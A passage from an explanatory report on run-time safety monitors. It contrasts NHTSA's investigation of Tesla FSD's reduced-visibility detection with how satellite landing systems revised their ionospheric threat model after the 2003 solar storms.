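The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

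Tesla's own analysis found that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes and would not have prevented the other six. The update may catch more than a third of dangerous situations, because the nine crashes exclude situations in which the old monitor worked. However, the analysis is not an independent test of the update, since Tesla knew of at least the fatal crash before it began working on the update.

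In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Without that information, investigators cannot tell which version of the monitor was running in a vehicle that later crashed.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene, according to a news report about a separate FSD investigation that the Canadian privacy association FIPA reposted. Drivers who watch the road as instructed may notice fog or glare before any monitor does.

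NHTSA doubts that drivers always understand this role. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it wrote that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing FSD's operational design domain (ODD). Krisher's *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, written for the Associated Press, reports that the agency had already asked Tesla to "revisit its communications". The agency believed that Tesla's public statements conflicted with its owner's manuals, which call for human supervision.

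Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare, according to the agency's closing summary of the first inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If this works, it removes one hazard, but the claim does not cover fog or dust. The capability also changes what the cameras deliver to the rest of the system, so any earlier calibration of the monitor would need repeating.

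Most of Tesla's detailed case is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, including its analysis of FSD's effectiveness. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their products. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's technical arguments mainly through NHTSA's summaries, and Tesla may have better evidence than the public record contains.

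### Questions worth copying

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Several in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would suit almost any run-time monitor:

| NHTSA's request to Tesla | Equivalent question for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Which reduced-visibility conditions can the system not recognise? | Can fog hide a pedestrian without setting off an alarm? |
| How long after an obscured area comes into view does the system recognise it, and when does the driver get an alert? | Does the alarm come at least four seconds before perception becomes inadequate? |
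| At what distances does the system detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare? | How far away can the camera network find a pedestrian at each level of visibility? |
| How many correct alarms, false alarms and misses did each version of the monitor produce, and at what threshold? | How many failures did the installed version miss at the installed threshold? |
| Did Tesla adjust the thresholds because of photon counting? | Did the engineers recalibrate after changing the camera? |
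| What did changes that reduced false alarms do to the other error rates? | How many more failures does the monitor miss since somebody raised the threshold? |

The request about timing splits the delay into stages, which helps locate the cause of a late warning. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) into a dust cloud, and a stopped vehicle is 150 metres inside it. The monitor takes 2 seconds to recognise the dust and another second to issue an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake. By then the car has travelled 112.5 metres and is 37.5 metres from the vehicle. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 45 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at 10 metres per second. If the monitor recognised the dust half a second sooner, the car would stop in time.

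The driver also has to notice the alert. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change could make drivers slower to respond even if the monitor detects poor visibility as well as before. A test that counted only the monitor's detections would not reveal this.

Another request concerns whether each of 15 public statements is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A manufacturer that calibrates its monitor for a limited range needs to describe that range consistently, because drivers may rely on the broadest description they hear.

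The agency also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The title is suggestive but does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

NHTSA asks how many fog, glare and dust examples are in Tesla's datasets, but does not explicitly ask for misses and false alarms separately in each condition. It also asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. An assessor who copied these requests would need to add both missing sets of figures, because without them nobody can work out how likely it is that perception is degraded when the monitor raises no alarm in fog.

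The definition of a relevant crash has changed too. The 2024 request counted crashes in which FSD was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, while the 2026 request shortens that window to 15 seconds. A crash 20 seconds after the driver took over would meet only the earlier definition, so a lower count under the new one would not necessarily mean the system had improved.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on crash records, the design of the alerts and the effects of reducing false alarms. The August deadline still applied to the requests about conditions the system cannot recognise, performance by condition, and counts of misses and false alarms. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still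 hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

### Error bounds for landing by satellite

A satellite navigation receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. The ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, delays the signal by a varying amount. A *ground-based augmentation system* (GBAS) corrects for this near an airport. Its receivers are at precisely surveyed positions, so it can calculate the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast a correction to approaching aircraft. The correction is accurate as long as the delay at the aircraft is nearly the same as at the airport.

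The aircraft also calculates a *protection level*, a bound that its position error should have only a tiny, stated probability of exceeding. For a Category I approach, in which the pilot must see the runway by a height of about 200 feet, the permitted risk of dangerously misleading guidance is about 2 in 10 million per approach. If the vertical protection level exceeds the *alert limit*, which is 10 metres at that height, the aircraft must not use the guidance.

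In simplified form, without faults in the ground receivers, the vertical protection level is

VPL = K × √(Σ_i s_i² σ_i²).

Here σ_i is the standard deviation assumed for the error that remains in the measured distance to satellite *i* after correction, and *s_i* is how far a one-metre error in that distance moves the calculated height. *K* is about 5.8 and is calculated from the permitted risk, assuming that a normal distribution bounds the errors. The values of *s_i* depend on where the satellites are in the sky, and if they are poorly spread, one satellite may have a large effect on the height.

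Valentin contrasts integrity monitoring in satellite navigation receivers, whose guarantees come from first principles, with learned components, which have to rely on testing. The receivers need a mathematical derivation because confirming a risk of 2 in 10 million by experiment would take about 15 million independent landing approaches without a failure. But the guarantees hold only if the derivation's assumptions about errors are correct.

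### The storms of 2003

On an ordinary day, the ionospheric delay at two receivers differs by a few millimetres for each kilometre between them. During the severe solar storms of late October and November 2003, steep fronts formed in the ionosphere over the United States, and on 20 November receivers in Ohio recorded a difference of more than 400 millimetres per kilometre. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres per kilometre, this would be about 100 standard deviations from the mean, which is more than any sensible choice of *K* allows for.

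The danger grows with the distance between the aircraft and the ground station. It also grows with the time over which the receiver smooths its measurements, because the delay changes while the aircraft flies through the front. If the front is wide enough, the error in one satellite's distance is roughly

error = g × (x + 2τv),

where *g* is the change in delay per kilometre, *x* the distance from the station, τ the smoothing time and *v* the aircraft's speed. With *g* at 425 millimetres per kilometre, *x* at 6 kilometres, τ at 100 seconds and *v* at 70 metres per second, the error is 0.425 × (6 + 14) = 8.5 metres. At 4 millimetres per kilometre it would be only 8 centimetres.

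The ground station cannot always detect the front. If the front crosses the aircraft's signal path to the satellite but not the station's, the station records nothing unusual and broadcasts a correction that is wrong for the aircraft.

### A larger threat model

Engineers responded by adding these fronts to the *threat model*, the list of conditions in which the system must remain safe. They described each front by its steepness, width and speed, and used the recorded storms to set limits for each property. For satellites high in the sky over the United States, the steepness limit was about 425 millimetres per kilometre, slightly above the worst value they had measured.

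Raising every σ_i enough to cover such a front would have made the guidance unavailable almost all the time. Engineers instead used *geometry screening*, which excludes combinations of satellites in which an undetected front would be dangerous. Because such storms are rare, they accepted errors above the usual alert limit, up to about 29 metres at a height of 200 feet. They based this figure on the clearance from obstacles.

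Suppose σ is 0.5 metres for each of six satellites, and a front can cause an error of 8.5 metres in any two of them:

| | Strong geometry | Weak geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each satellite on height (*s*) | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 2.5, 1, −1, −1, −1, −0.5 |
| Protection level in the ordinary model | 7.1 m | 9.4 m |
| Worst height error in a front | 17 m | 30 m |
| Protection level after raising σ to 0.55 m | 7.8 m | 10.3 m |

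Both geometries pass the ordinary check because their protection levels are below 10 metres, but in the weak one a front could cause an error above 29 metres. The ground station calculates in advance the error a front could cause for each set of satellites an aircraft might be using. It then broadcasts a slightly larger σ, which raises the weak geometry's protection level above 10 metres, so the aircraft rejects that geometry but can still use the strong one. The aircraft needs no new software because it still applies the same formula and limit.

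In a storm, the error could reach 17 metres even with a protection level of 7.8 metres, and the safety argument for the storm depends on the separate limit of 29 metres. The method also reduces availability on calm days, because a station that cannot rule out a front has to exclude weak satellite geometries all the time.

The new model is also calibrated only for a certain range. Its limits come from data on storms over the United States, and later measurements near the magnetic equator found steeper changes in delay, so an airport there needs a threat model based on local data.

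### Stating and revising the range

The landing system's engineers had stated their assumptions about the ionosphere as numbers, so when the 2003 measurements exceeded those numbers, they could calculate how large the position error might become and which satellite geometries made it dangerous. They also made the change before the first US system received approval in 2009. The public record on Tesla's monitor contains no comparable limits for fog, glare or dust. The regulator is still asking which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, almost five years after Tesla began installing it.

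The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla. A few measurable quantities describe an ionospheric front, and receivers at known positions can measure its effect directly. Many more things can spoil a camera image, and the effect depends on what is behind the fog or glare. Tesla may also have stated limits in its confidential documents. But visibility in metres, the position of the sun and the time between the camera's view becoming obscured and the alert are all measurable, so a manufacturer can state at least part of the range in numbers.

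The shuttle's engineers could also apply the reasoning behind geometry screening. They would assume that the monitor misses a failure, calculate the worst result, and permit only the speeds and places where that result is tolerable. In fog, where the monitor missed 24 of 60 failures, this is safer than relying on an alarm. It still depends on estimating the worst case correctly, and the Ohio measurements show that a later event may exceed the worst case on record.
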